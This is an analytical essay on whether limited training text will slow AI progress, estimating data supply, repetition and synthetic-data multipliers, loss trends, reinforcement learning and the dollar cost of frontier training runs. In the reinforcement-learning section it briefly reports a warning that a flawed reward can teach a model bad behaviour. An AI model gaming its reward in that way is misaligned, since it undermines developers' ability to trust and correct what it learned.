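The evidence for all three values is weak at frontier scale. Yang's test used 2,000 times less unique text than the central estimate of U, and almost a million times less compute than the four-epoch run in the worked example. The advantage over repetition that Yu and Xiong measured shrank as their models grew from 400 million to 2 billion parameters. All of these tests used dense models. Tramel says practitioners find repetition beyond about two epochs more harmful in mixture-of-experts models. If that is right,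 synthetic text could be worth more to a sparse frontier model than these multipliers suggest.

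## The case for and against a data wall

Repetition and synthetic data stretch the supply of text, but they don't make it unlimited. According to the data-wall argument, this shortage will sharply slow the gains from larger training runs. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, gave the best-known version at the NeurIPS research conference in December 2024. He said that computing power keeps growing while data does not, because "we have but one internet", according to Computing's *Genuinely intelligent AI will be unpredictable, warns former OpenAI chief scientist*. He concluded that pretraining as we know it would end, and that AI agents and synthetic data would come next.

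The argument needs four premises:

1. The supply of human text is close to fixed.
2. Repeated and synthetic text is worth less than fresh text.
3. Better models require larger runs, and larger runs require more text.
4. No other source of progress makes up the difference.

Few researchers dispute that text is limited or that the substitutes for it are imperfect. Researchers disagree more about whether progress requires ever larger training runs and how much progress is possible by other means.

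### How high the wall would be

Text is becoming harder to collect as well as scarce. An audit by Shayne Longpre of MIT and his colleagues, reported in *Nature* in December 2024, covered the best and most heavily used web sources in three common training sets. It found that site owners had restricted crawlers from less than 3% of the tokens in 2023 and from 20–33% a year later. Villalobos told the magazine that even a tenfold increase in the stock of text would delay a data wall by only about three years. The formulas above give a similar answer, since ten times as much text raises the one-pass compute limit 100-fold, and compute growing fourfold a year takes 3.3 years to grow that much.

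The loss formula shows what would happen if the first three premises were all true. The figures below use one-third for both of its exponents, as *Neural Scaling Universality* proposes.

In a compute-optimal run, having too few parameters and having too little text add equally to the loss, because otherwise the developer could lower the loss by shifting compute between model size and training text. With unlimited fresh text, both additions shrink in inverse proportion to the sixth root of compute, so halving them takes 2⁶, or 64, times as much compute.

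If the amount of text is fixed at U, a larger model shrinks only the parameter penalty, so half of the reducible loss at the one-pass limit always remains. Even an infinitely large model would do no better than a run on fresh text with 64 times the one-pass compute.

That ceiling rises with the square of the effective amount of text. Four epochs, which are worth about 3.7 times U under Muennighoff's formula, raise it to about 880 times the one-pass compute. The central estimate for synthetic data raises it to about 2,000 times. Frontier compute, growing fourfold a year, would take five and a half years to increase that much. The true ceiling is probably lower, since larger models may tolerate fewer epochs. A developer would also need far more than 2,000 times the one-pass compute to get close to it. Still, the formula predicts a gradual flattening over several years rather than a sudden stop.

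Doubling the training text for a model of fixed size removes only about a fifth of the loss due to limited text. This gives some support to people who think more text would add little because the thousandth article on a subject mostly repeats the first 999. But if new text adds so little, running out of it can't do much harm either, so their argument is a reason to expect slow gains from pretraining with or without a shortage.

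### Whether progress depends on larger runs

The third premise looks weaker than it did in 2024. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarizes Kaplan's account of progress at Anthropic. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in what models can do, and that a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in a single run. Compute remains perhaps the most important resource, but much of it goes into experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning.

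At 60 tokens per parameter, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs about 32 trillion tokens, which is less than the low estimate of U. If developers could keep improving their models at that scale, they might never need a data-constrained run.

That conclusion depends heavily on the ratio of tokens to parameters. Patel and Han (2026) say in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* that developers overtrain frontier models by up to 100 times relative to the Chinchilla optimum. At 100 times, or 2,000 tokens per parameter, the same 10²⁶ FLOP would require about 180 trillion tokens, nearly twice the central estimate of U. This is the top of their range, but at that ratio a developer can run short of text without a record-breaking budget.

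Algorithmic progress can also increase the demand for text. Mixture-of-experts models, for example, save compute but want more tokens per active parameter. Only improvements in data efficiency, meaning that a model learns more from each token, directly ease a shortage. Suppose a new method makes every token worth m of the old ones. The best model for U tokens is then m times larger, and the one-pass limit rises to

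C = 6mU²/r

If data efficiency improves by a factor of m, a run at the new data limit reaches a loss that would previously have taken m² times the old limit's compute. Doubling data efficiency delays the limit by only six months if compute grows fourfold a year, but it lets a run on the same text supply match one that would previously have needed four times the old limit's compute. This also makes a data-constrained run more worthwhile.

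Patel and Han tried to measure separately the gains from better data and from better models. They chose a public training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on combinations of the two with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Newer data reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, compared with 3.7 for newer recipes. The two kinds of gain were mostly independent. The 2019 dataset had only about 9 billion tokens, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The later datasets came from much larger crawls, with text selected by trained classifiers.

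This is some of the better evidence for a data wall. If most of the progress came from collecting and selecting text, and the stock of text is nearly fixed, that progress should eventually stall. Patel and Han raise this possibility, though they say they have no active reason to expect it and did not test synthetic data.

Their result may not carry over to frontier models, because small models benefit more from strict filtering, as Mohri and colleagues also found. Patel and Han also think the main value of better model designs was to make much larger runs possible, which an experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP can't measure. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) likewise argues that many algorithms help little in small runs but a lot in large ones, so estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the scale of the runs used to measure it.

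### What the loss curves show

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published the pretraining loss of successive models, and loss is still falling at both companies. OpenAI tested 13 models on a fixed set of code from its own codebase. GPT-3.5, from 2022, had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 had about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The table, based on 机器之心's reporting, lists later models from both companies with capability scores that Anthropic calculated by combining many benchmarks.

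| Model | Released | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
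| Claude Fable 5.2 | Autumn 2026 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

The companies used different test data, so the losses are comparable only within each company. Each has an unreleased model with a lower loss, 0.732 at OpenAI and 0.225 at Anthropic.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that loss in OpenAI's series began falling about seven times faster in February 2026. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines that meet in that month, with loss falling by 0.022 a year before it and by 0.156 a year afterwards. Other ways of fitting the trend put the speed-up at between four and ten times, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work.

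Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, before the drop, loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. That plateau could have seemed to confirm a data wall. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, and that once it fixed the problem, it could apply two years of accumulated research and spare compute almost at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms.

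If gw is right, a lack of text didn't hold OpenAI back, but the rapid fall in loss is partly catch-up and shouldn't be extrapolated. Loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-6.2 Astra. This is roughly twice the rate METR found before 2026, a smaller change than a factor of seven.

Anthropic's series supports the more modest reading. Its loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. Between then and November, the date of the best unreleased model, it fell by about 0.043 a year, roughly twice as fast, although this compares an unreleased model with released ones. Techkoll reports that METR also found the acceleration less clear at Anthropic, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026.

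Capability indexes show no matching acceleration in early 2026. In a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports, METR suggests this is because models also differ in how well they use a long answer to work through a problem. Gains in that skill can raise benchmark scores without changing loss, and the mix of such gains and reductions in loss has varied over time in OpenAI's models.

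The measurements have weaknesses too. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer packed more code into each token, each token would have become harder to predict. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, it could hide real progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, but it wouldn't explain a drop in 2026.

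A private codebase is a sensible test because its contents are unlikely to appear in web crawls, but a falling loss on code is weak evidence about the supply of good prose. A model can get better at predicting code because its developer added more code to the training mix, which Raschka (2026) mentions in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as a possible source of future gains. Programs can also check synthetic code automatically.

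Neither company has disclosed what text its models trained on, so outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from new text. The drop in loss from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra corresponds to about 30 times the compute under the 2020 rule that ten times the compute lowers loss by 11%. This estimate is rough because the rule comes from web text. OpenAI could have achieved the drop with a much larger run on more than five times as much text, or with better algorithms on the same text. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Determining the contribution of new text would also require the number of unique tokens.

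The curves rule out the claim that a shortage of text had stopped pretraining progress by the end of 2026. They are much weaker evidence about what happens beyond the one-pass limit, because many of these models were probably too small to reach it.

### Images, video and conversations with users

Images and video offer far more raw data than text. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, calculated in 2024 that a person would need 170,000 years to read the 10 trillion tokens used to train a language model of the time. He estimated that a four-year-old has already taken in 50 times as much data through vision alone.

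The volume of data is a poor guide to its usefulness, though. Successive frames of a video are nearly identical, and few of them teach a model about subjects such as tax law. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford had recommended specialized scientific data, such as genomes and astronomical observations, as an untapped supply. Discussing that kind of data, Villalobos told *Nature* that there seemed to be some transfer between types of data, but that he was "not very hopeful" about relying on it.

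A forecaster could include video by converting it into an equivalent amount of text. If a video token is worth a fraction w of a text token for the tasks that matter, V video tokens add w × V to U. With 1,000 trillion video tokens, a w of 0.1 would double the central estimate, while a w of 0.01 would add 10%. Without good measurements of w at frontier scale, it is safer to leave video out of the central case. A developer might still train on video because customers want models that understand it. That training would use chips that could have gone to a data-constrained text run, and could postpone the text run indefinitely.

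Conversations with users are closer to what a language model needs. OpenAI said in early 2024 that it was generating about 100 billion words a day, or more than 36 trillion a year. At 0.8 words per token, that is about 45 trillion tokens, enough to match the largest disclosed training sets. However, all of it is model output, so it counts as synthetic data. Users add evidence about which answers worked. They correct mistakes, rephrase their questions and run the code, and a developer can use those reactions to select better synthetic text or design training tasks.

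User data grows with the number of customers, unlike old web pages, but the rules for using it vary. *Nature* found that the video-conferencing company Zoom had promised not to train on customer content, while the transcription service Otter trained on recordings after removing identifying details. User data probably raises the quality of a data-constrained run more than it raises U.

### Reinforcement learning

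The best evidence that models can improve without new text comes from comparing models with nearly the same pretraining. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, yet their capability scores rise from 127 to 149. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet also had the same loss, but 3.7 scored about ten points more. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss than o3 but scored 12 points less.

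Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, while non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. Reinforcement learning may not account for all of the faster progress, since developers also began letting models generate much longer answers around the same time. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of four measures, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools. Recent reinforcement learning has not focused on that kind of task.

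Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how fast models would improve if pretraining did not. Among open-weight reasoning models, capability at a fixed pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as the group's best score, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. The result was similar for loss on code and on web text. Ivanov is unsure whether it applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a data wall that completely stopped pretraining from improving would cut the pace of progress by about half.

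Reinforcement learning may not sustain that pace forever. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* argues that OpenAI and Anthropic each had a single speed-up of about twofold, at different times, and that large-scale reinforcement learning plausibly explains both. On this view, the method raised the rate of progress only once. Reinforcement learning also needs material of its own, namely tasks whose answers a program or a person can judge. Anthropic runs thousands of such training environments, and 机器之心 reports Kaplan's warning that a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model bad behaviour.

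Reinforcement learning mainly competes with data-constrained pretraining runs for a developer's budget. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) suggests that existing pretrained models may already be good enough for reinforcement learning to produce an AI researcher better than any human. If so, developers might spend their next large budget on reinforcement learning, and the text shortage would matter little until much later. Automated researchers could also work on the shortage itself. Patel and Han cite Ryan Greenblatt's observation that many past improvements in training data are the kind that such researchers could find by trial and error.

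But reinforcement learning builds on what a model learned in pretraining, so it can achieve more with a stronger starting model. It also gives developers more reason to overtrain small models, which uses up the text sooner. Reinforcement learning can therefore delay a data-constrained run by drawing money away from pretraining, while increasing the demand for text in the pretraining runs that developers still fund.

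### Scarcity, cost and progress

People who argue about the data wall often defend one of three claims and attack another.

The claim that text is scarce is well supported for compute-optimal runs above roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, and for heavily overtrained models at lower budgets. It is much less clear for ordinary runs of 10²⁶ FLOP or below, where the largest disclosed training sets would be almost large enough.

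*Progress takes more compute when data is scarce.* Small-scale experiments consistently support this, although their estimates of the size of the effect differ. At nine epochs and 150 tokens per parameter, for example, repeating data wastes about 20% of the compute under Muennighoff's formula and nearly half under Chai and Xiong's, if either holds for frontier models. Better data efficiency would reduce the extra compute needed and give developers more reason to spend it.

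The evidence that data scarcity stops progress is poor. Loss was still falling in late 2026, and capability rose substantially even in periods when loss did not fall. The fixed-text formula implies a ceiling for pretraining, but compute would have to grow for years to approach it. A convincing case for a wall would need a run that passed its one-pass limit with a known number of unique tokens and then ended with a loss well above what the repetition laws predict, and no developer has published one.

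## Turning training compute into dollars

On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which accounted for most AI chip spending in 2025, a training run costs roughly $0.7 billion per 10²⁷ FLOP (plausible range $0.5–1 billion). This amortized cost covers energy and the run's share of the hardware cost. Buying enough chips to finish a 10²⁷ FLOP run in six months costs about $6 billion, so a forecast that confuses the two costs is wrong by nearly a factor of ten.

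### From operations to chips

The number of chips follows from the training compute, C:

chips = C ÷ (peak speed × utilization × seconds)

Peak speed comes from the manufacturer's specifications. In *Musings on Text Data Wall (Oct 2024)*, Nesov considered a run of 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP that repeats 100 trillion tokens 20 times. He assumed Nvidia's B200 chip, with a peak of 2.2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

1. At 30% utilization, each chip achieves 6.6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second.
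2. Six months is about 1.6 × 10⁷ seconds, so each chip contributes about 10²² FLOP.
3. The run therefore needs about 15 million chips.
4. Each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the data center, for a total of 30 gigawatts.
5. The whole system costs about $800 billion, or $53,000 per chip.

Nesov didn't expect anyone to do this with B200s, because later chips would be more cost-efficient, but he thought a run of that size was plausibly not too far away.

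### The price of the cluster and the cost of the run

The $800 billion buys a system that still has years of use left when the run ends. The cost of the run itself is closer to

amortized cost = purchase price × (length of run ÷ useful life) + energy

If the chips last four years, six months of their use costs $100 billion. Running 30 gigawatts for six months takes about 131 billion kilowatt-hours, which costs another $11 billion at the 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour that Epoch AI estimates for US data centers. The run would then cost about $110 billion, or roughly a seventh of the purchase price.

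The ratio of the hardware's purchase price to the run's amortized cost depends on how long the run lasts. To finish in three months, the developer would need 30 million chips costing $1.6 trillion, but the amortized cost would still be about $110 billion. *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on hardware worth $800 million, at an amortized cost of $40 million. The amortized cost is the one to compare with a run's expected benefit, but someone first has to raise the money to buy the hardware.

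Nesov's *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) shows how news reports can confuse readers by giving different dollar figures for the same gigawatt of computing capacity. A figure of $10 billion could be the cost of the buildings and power supply, or one year's payments by the AI company. $30 billion is the cost of the computing hardware, $45 billion is the hardware and buildings together, and $60 billion is a five-year contract that includes the cloud provider's profit.

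### Depreciation instead of a fixed lifetime

Cottier's team did not assume that hardware lasts a fixed number of years. They assumed that chips lose value as better ones come out, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth about 72% of its original price after one year. The cost of a run is the value that the chips lose while it lasts:

hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × chip-hours ÷ 8,760 × 0.32

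In the formula, 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is 0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10. The formula uses chip-hours because outsiders can often estimate them from training compute without knowing how many chips the developer used or for how long. The team then added the cost of energy, based on the chips' rated power, the share of it they typically draw, and the overhead for cooling and power distribution.

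If Nesov's $800 billion system is new when the run starts, the exact version of this formula gives a hardware cost of about $120 billion, compared with $100 billion assuming a four-year lifetime. The cost rises to about $145 billion at the faster rate of improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023. Faster progress makes new chips cheaper but also makes existing ones lose value sooner, so it doesn't immediately lower the cost of a run on hardware the developer already owns.

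The method may underestimate costs. Cottier and colleagues could check it against only two models for which both the cost and the computing resources were public. They estimated $0.8 million for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, but the true cost was probably about $1.2 million. For Meta's OPT-175B they estimated $0.7 million, compared with $2 million based on the training logbook. They considered their estimates for models trained on GPUs generally accurate to within a factor of three or four.

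### A price for 10²⁷ FLOP

Nvidia's GB200, a Blackwell chip, has a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. At 40% utilization, it achieves about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP therefore takes 10¹² chip-seconds, which is 278 million chip-hours or 31,700 chip-years. Multiplying the chip-years by the price of one chip for a year gives the cost in dollars.

| Basis for the price | Cost of one chip for a year | Cost of 10²⁷ FLOP |
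|---|---|---|
| A $55,000 chip that lasts four years, plus energy | $15,000 | $0.5 billion |
| The same chip with depreciation as in Cottier and colleagues, plus energy | $19,000 | $0.6 billion |
| Epoch AI's model of a whole data center | $21,000 | $0.7 billion |
| Nesov's 2025 estimate for a whole data center | $25,000 | $0.8 billion |
| Renting a B200 at $3.68 an hour | $32,000 | $1.0 billion |

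The first two rows leave out most of the cost of the building. The third starts from Epoch AI's estimate that a gigawatt of GB200 servers costs $8.5 billion a year, including construction, land, maintenance, taxes and the cost of capital. Dividing that by the 400,000 chips per gigawatt given in *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* yields $21,000 per chip per year. This is probably slightly high, because Epoch AI's gigawatt covers only the computing equipment, while Nesov's includes cooling and other overheads. The rental figure is slightly low, because a B200 is about a tenth slower than a GB200.

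The whole-data-center figure of $0.7 billion is the best default because it includes the cost of the building. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the initial cost of a one-gigawatt data center at $38 billion. The brokerage Bernstein calculated about $35 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025), while Nvidia had said $50–60 billion. Bernstein thought Nvidia's estimate was probably based on later, more expensive generations of chips.

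The next table applies Epoch AI's prices to four sizes of run that matter for the text supply. Every run lasts six months.

| Training compute | Example | Amortized cost | Chips | Power | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | Central one-pass limit for a sparse model | $0.7 billion | 63,000 | 0.16 GW | $6 billion |
| 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP | Four epochs for the same kind of model | $11 billion | 1 million | 2.5 GW | $100 billion |
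| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP | The full effective stock of the indexed web | $35 billion | 3.2 million | 8 GW | $300 billion |
| 1.6 × 10²⁹ FLOP | Nesov's 20 epochs | $110 billion | 10 million | 25 GW | $1 trillion |

Nesov's run would need fewer current chips than he calculated in 2024, but the total purchase price is higher. His original figures imply about $27 billion per gigawatt, and a year later he estimated $40–50 billion. The amortized cost is almost unchanged because the longer effective lifetime in Epoch AI's model offsets much of the higher price.

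The $35 billion estimate for 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP is also higher than the $25 billion implied by renting 3.7 million GPUs for 100 days. The earlier $25 billion estimate requires each chip to achieve about 1.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, roughly 1.5 times the speed of the GB200 in these tables. Whether that speed is realistic depends on the model's design and the numerical precision the chips use.

### Utilization

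Chips rarely come close to their peak speed, because they are often idle until data arrives from memory or other chips. Cottier and colleagues note that the BLOOM team reported 48% utilization for a dense model trained on 384 chips. High utilization is harder to reach with larger clusters and sparser models.

Nvidia's *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) describes the extra difficulties of training sparse models. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. All 685 billion have to be kept in memory across many chips, and each token has to be sent to the chips that hold its experts. Without optimization, this traffic can take up to 60% of the training time. The experts are also small, so each one gives a chip little work at a time. Matrix multiplication, the arithmetic the chips do best, takes about 70% of the time in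 a dense Llama 3 model and less than half in DeepSeek-V3.

After extensive optimization, Nvidia's software trained DeepSeek-V3 at 1.05 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on each GB200, close to the speed used to calculate the $0.7 billion price. The training used 8-bit arithmetic, and its speed was 21% of the chip's 8-bit peak, or 42% of its 16-bit peak. A forecaster who assumes 40% utilization of the 8-bit peak will therefore overestimate the speed by a factor of about two and underestimate the price by about half.

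The measured speed is for a system that is working properly. Over a long run, hardware failures, restarts and work lost since the last saved copy of the model lower the average. On the other hand, a frontier developer can put more engineering work into a single model than a general software library gets. For a sparse model, 30–40% of the 16-bit peak seems a reasonable range.

### What lower precision changes

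A 16-bit number takes twice as much memory as an 8-bit one and four times as much as a 4-bit one. Chips can do more operations per second on shorter numbers. The GB200's peak is about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 5 × 10¹⁵ in 8-bit and, according to *LatentMoE* (2026), 10¹⁶ in 4-bit.

Real training speeds up much less. *Quartet II* (2026) measured complete training steps on eight B200s and found that 4-bit training was 1.48 times as fast as 16-bit training for a 3.3-billion-parameter model and 1.68 times as fast for an 11-billion-parameter model. Parts of the calculation still run at higher precision, and converting between formats takes time. The speed-up grew with model size, so a dense frontier model might gain more, but these tests provide little evidence about a sparse model limited by communication.

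The drop in quality appears small. In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a 12-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens in Nvidia's 4-bit format had a slightly higher loss than one trained in 8-bit, and almost the same test scores. Switching to a more precise format near the end of training reduced the gap. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) compared several 4-bit methods on models with up to 30 billion parameters and found that some layers still had to use higher precision. These results show that 4-bit training can work beyond small scale, but they may not hold for a model with trillions of active parameters.

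FLOP counts treat a 4-bit operation and a 16-bit operation as equal, although the 4-bit operation costs less and may contribute slightly less to the model's training. Two runs of 10²⁷ FLOP can therefore have different prices and slightly different results. For a forecast, estimating the speed a chip achieves in real training is safer than combining a peak speed from one format with a utilization figure from another.

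### How quickly computing gets cheaper

Epoch AI estimates that price-performance has improved by 49% a year since 2023, after inflation, with a 90% interval from 36% to 66%. Its older estimate was 35% a year, and the rate in Cottier's formula is about 38%. Over three years, the price of computing falls by a factor of 3.3 at 49% annual growth, compared with 2.5 at 35%.

Price-performance rose by only 6% a year from early 2023 to mid-2024, while most buyers were still purchasing the H100, Nvidia's previous leading chip. It then roughly doubled in a year as spending moved to Blackwell. Because the data include only one such jump, the 49% average depends heavily on when the next generation arrives and what Nvidia charges for it. Nvidia was already promoting its next platform, Vera Rubin, in November 2026, so another jump may be under way.

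Epoch AI's measure multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doesn't improve the score if it only doubles the speed, so any real gain from a shorter format comes on top of the trend. But the measure uses peak speeds, which can make progress look faster than it is. By this measure, the GB300, a later Blackwell chip, offers 32% more performance per dollar than the GB200, but it trained DeepSeek-V3 only 18% faster in Nvidia's tests. Unless the GB300 is cheaper than the GB200, a developer training that model gets at most 18% more performance per dollar.

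The measure also covers only the chips. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of owning a data center in Epoch AI's model. If server costs per operation fell by a third and nothing else changed, the total would fall by only a fifth. The reduction should be larger than that, because new chips usually do more work per watt and so need less building and cooling for the same computation. Applying 49% to the whole cost of a run is still somewhat optimistic.

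Training on Google's chips may cost less. Epoch AI finds that the TPU v6e delivers about 2.5 times the performance per dollar of the GB300. However, Epoch values TPUs at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and Nvidia's chips at their selling price, which includes Nvidia's profit. Nesov estimated that removing Nvidia's margin would lower the total cost of computing by up to 25%. He also calculated that a gigawatt of Google's newer TPUv7 chips has about twice the peak 8-bit speed of a gigawatt of GB200s. If both achieved similar utilization, a developer with access to TPUv7s might pay half the central price or less.

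### Why runs don't last for years

A longer run needs fewer chips. Over nine months, Nesov's run would take 10 million B200s instead of 15 million, which cuts the purchase price to about $530 billion. Over three years, it would take 2.5 million. But the developer would spend the last two years training an outdated model on old hardware, and a competitor who started later could finish first.

Epoch AI estimates that runs longer than about nine months stop paying. Suppose a developer wants a model ready by a certain date. Starting earlier gives the run more time but commits it to older chips and training methods. If chips become 1.35 times more cost-effective a year and algorithms three times more efficient, the best length is

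1 ÷ (ln 1.35 + ln 3) = 0.71 years, or 8.6 months

Epoch AI's 90% interval for the best run length is 6 to 14 months, mostly because the rate of algorithmic progress is uncertain. Using 1.49 for the chips shortens the best length to eight months. The calculation assumes that progress is smooth and that a developer can't adopt improvements during a run. In practice, developers can add new chips partway through, which makes longer runs more attractive, but changing the model's basic design is much harder.

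Frontier training times have been growing about 1.4x a year, and on that trend they will reach the limit around 2027. Longer runs accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Once runs stop getting longer, developers will have to make up the difference with more chips, so the purchase price of the cluster will rise faster than before even if the amortized cost stays on trend.

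### Rental prices and memory

Rental prices provide a check on all these estimates because they already include the building, energy and financing. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* puts the average price of an H100 at $6.62 an hour in late 2023 and $2.79 in July 2025. The price then stopped falling, and was $2.80 in March 2026. Contract prices rose from $1.45–1.95 in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and chips available without a contract had sold out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also describes capacity as very hard to find in early 2026.

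The shortage had not clearly ended by the autumn. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports a median advertised price of $3.53 an hour in October, well above the $2.74 paid in transactions. At $2.74 an hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP on H100s would cost about $1.9 billion, nearly twice as much as on rented B200s.

These prices conflict with the assumption in Cottier's method that old chips lose value as new ones improve. An H100 that could be rented out for more in April 2026 than six months earlier had lost hardly any value. But using it for a training run meant giving up that rent, so the run's economic cost was higher than the depreciation suggests. Cottier and colleagues found that estimates based on rental prices were, on average, about twice as high as those from their own method. In a shortage, the higher estimate is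 closer to the developer's real cost.

The cost of memory is one reason chip prices might not fall on schedule. Memory made up 52% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2024 and 63% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Demand then exceeded supply, and Epoch AI reports that memory prices spiked in early 2026.

How much higher memory prices raise the cost of a data center depends on how Nvidia prices its servers. By Nesov's estimates, a one-gigawatt data center contains about $20 billion of Nvidia servers, sold at a margin of up to 70%. At a 70% margin, the components cost about $6 billion, of which memory accounts for nearly $4 billion. Doubling memory prices would make the data center about 10% more expensive if Nvidia passed on only the extra cost, and about a third more expensive if it kept the same percentage margin.

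### Experiments, failures and staff

The price per 10²⁷ FLOP covers one successful run. Developers also run experiments, train smaller versions, abandon failed attempts and fine-tune the result. Cottier's team estimated that this work raises total compute to 1.2–4 times that of the final run, with a median of 2.2. For GPT-4, the amortized hardware cost was about $90 million for the whole project, compared with $40 million for the final run including energy. Applying the median raises the cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run from $0.7 billion to about $1.5 billion.

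Staff costs, including equity, made up 29–49% of the development cost of the four models that Cottier's team examined in detail. That share probably doesn't apply to the largest runs considered here. Even at 29%, a project with $110 billion of computing costs would spend about $45 billion on research staff. A developer can increase its computing a hundredfold by buying more of the same chips, but it has no obvious use for a hundred times as many researchers.

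Cottier and colleagues also left out the cost of training data, the interest on money borrowed to buy hardware, and everything in the data center except the servers and network. Epoch AI's newer model covers the building and the cost of capital, which is another reason to prefer its price. Licensed text and synthetic data need separate entries in the budget.

### How the price moves

The table changes one input at a time from the central case of GB200s, 40% utilization and a six-month run. Both columns are for 10²⁷ FLOP.

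| Change | Amortized cost | Purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.7 billion | $6 billion |
| 30% utilization | $0.9 billion | $8 billion |
| 50% utilization, or an equal speed-up from 4-bit training | $0.5 billion | $5 billion |
| Computing equipment lasts three years | $1.0 billion | $6 billion |
| Computing equipment lasts seven years | $0.6 billion | $6 billion |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $0.7 billion | $6 billion |
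| Memory costs twice as much | $0.7–0.9 billion | $7–8 billion |
| Run lasts three months | $0.7 billion | $12 billion |
| Run lasts nine months | $0.7 billion | $4 billion |
| Two years of progress at 35% a year | $0.4 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Two years of progress at 49% a year | $0.3 billion | $2.7 billion |

Electricity makes up only about 7% of the annual cost, although finding 25 gigawatts for the largest run would be difficult at any price. The useful life of the equipment affects the cost more and is harder to observe, because it depends on how soon newer chips make the old ones not worth running. Two years of progress at 49% a year would reduce the purchase price of the 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP cluster from $300 billion to about $135 billion.

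## Whether developers can and will pay

A run can become data-constrained at a small fraction of that price. Training a sparse model once on 100 trillion unique tokens costs about $0.7 billion, while Epoch AI puts Anthropic's computing bill for July to September 2026 at almost $10 billion. Repeating the text four times is a harder decision because the run costs about $11 billion and occupies a million GB200s for six months, during which they can't serve paying customers.

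### Enough chips in one place

The largest known data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing speed of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Meta's Hyperion should reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028. At 40% utilization, each H100-equivalent performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so a run using the whole site would take the following times.

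| Training compute | H100-equivalents for a six-month run | Time on Colossus 2 | Time on Hyperion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP (one pass) | 160,000 | 19 days | 8 days |
| 1.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP (four epochs) | 2.5 million | 10 months | 4 months |
| 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP (full indexed web) | 7.9 million | 2.6 years | 13 months |

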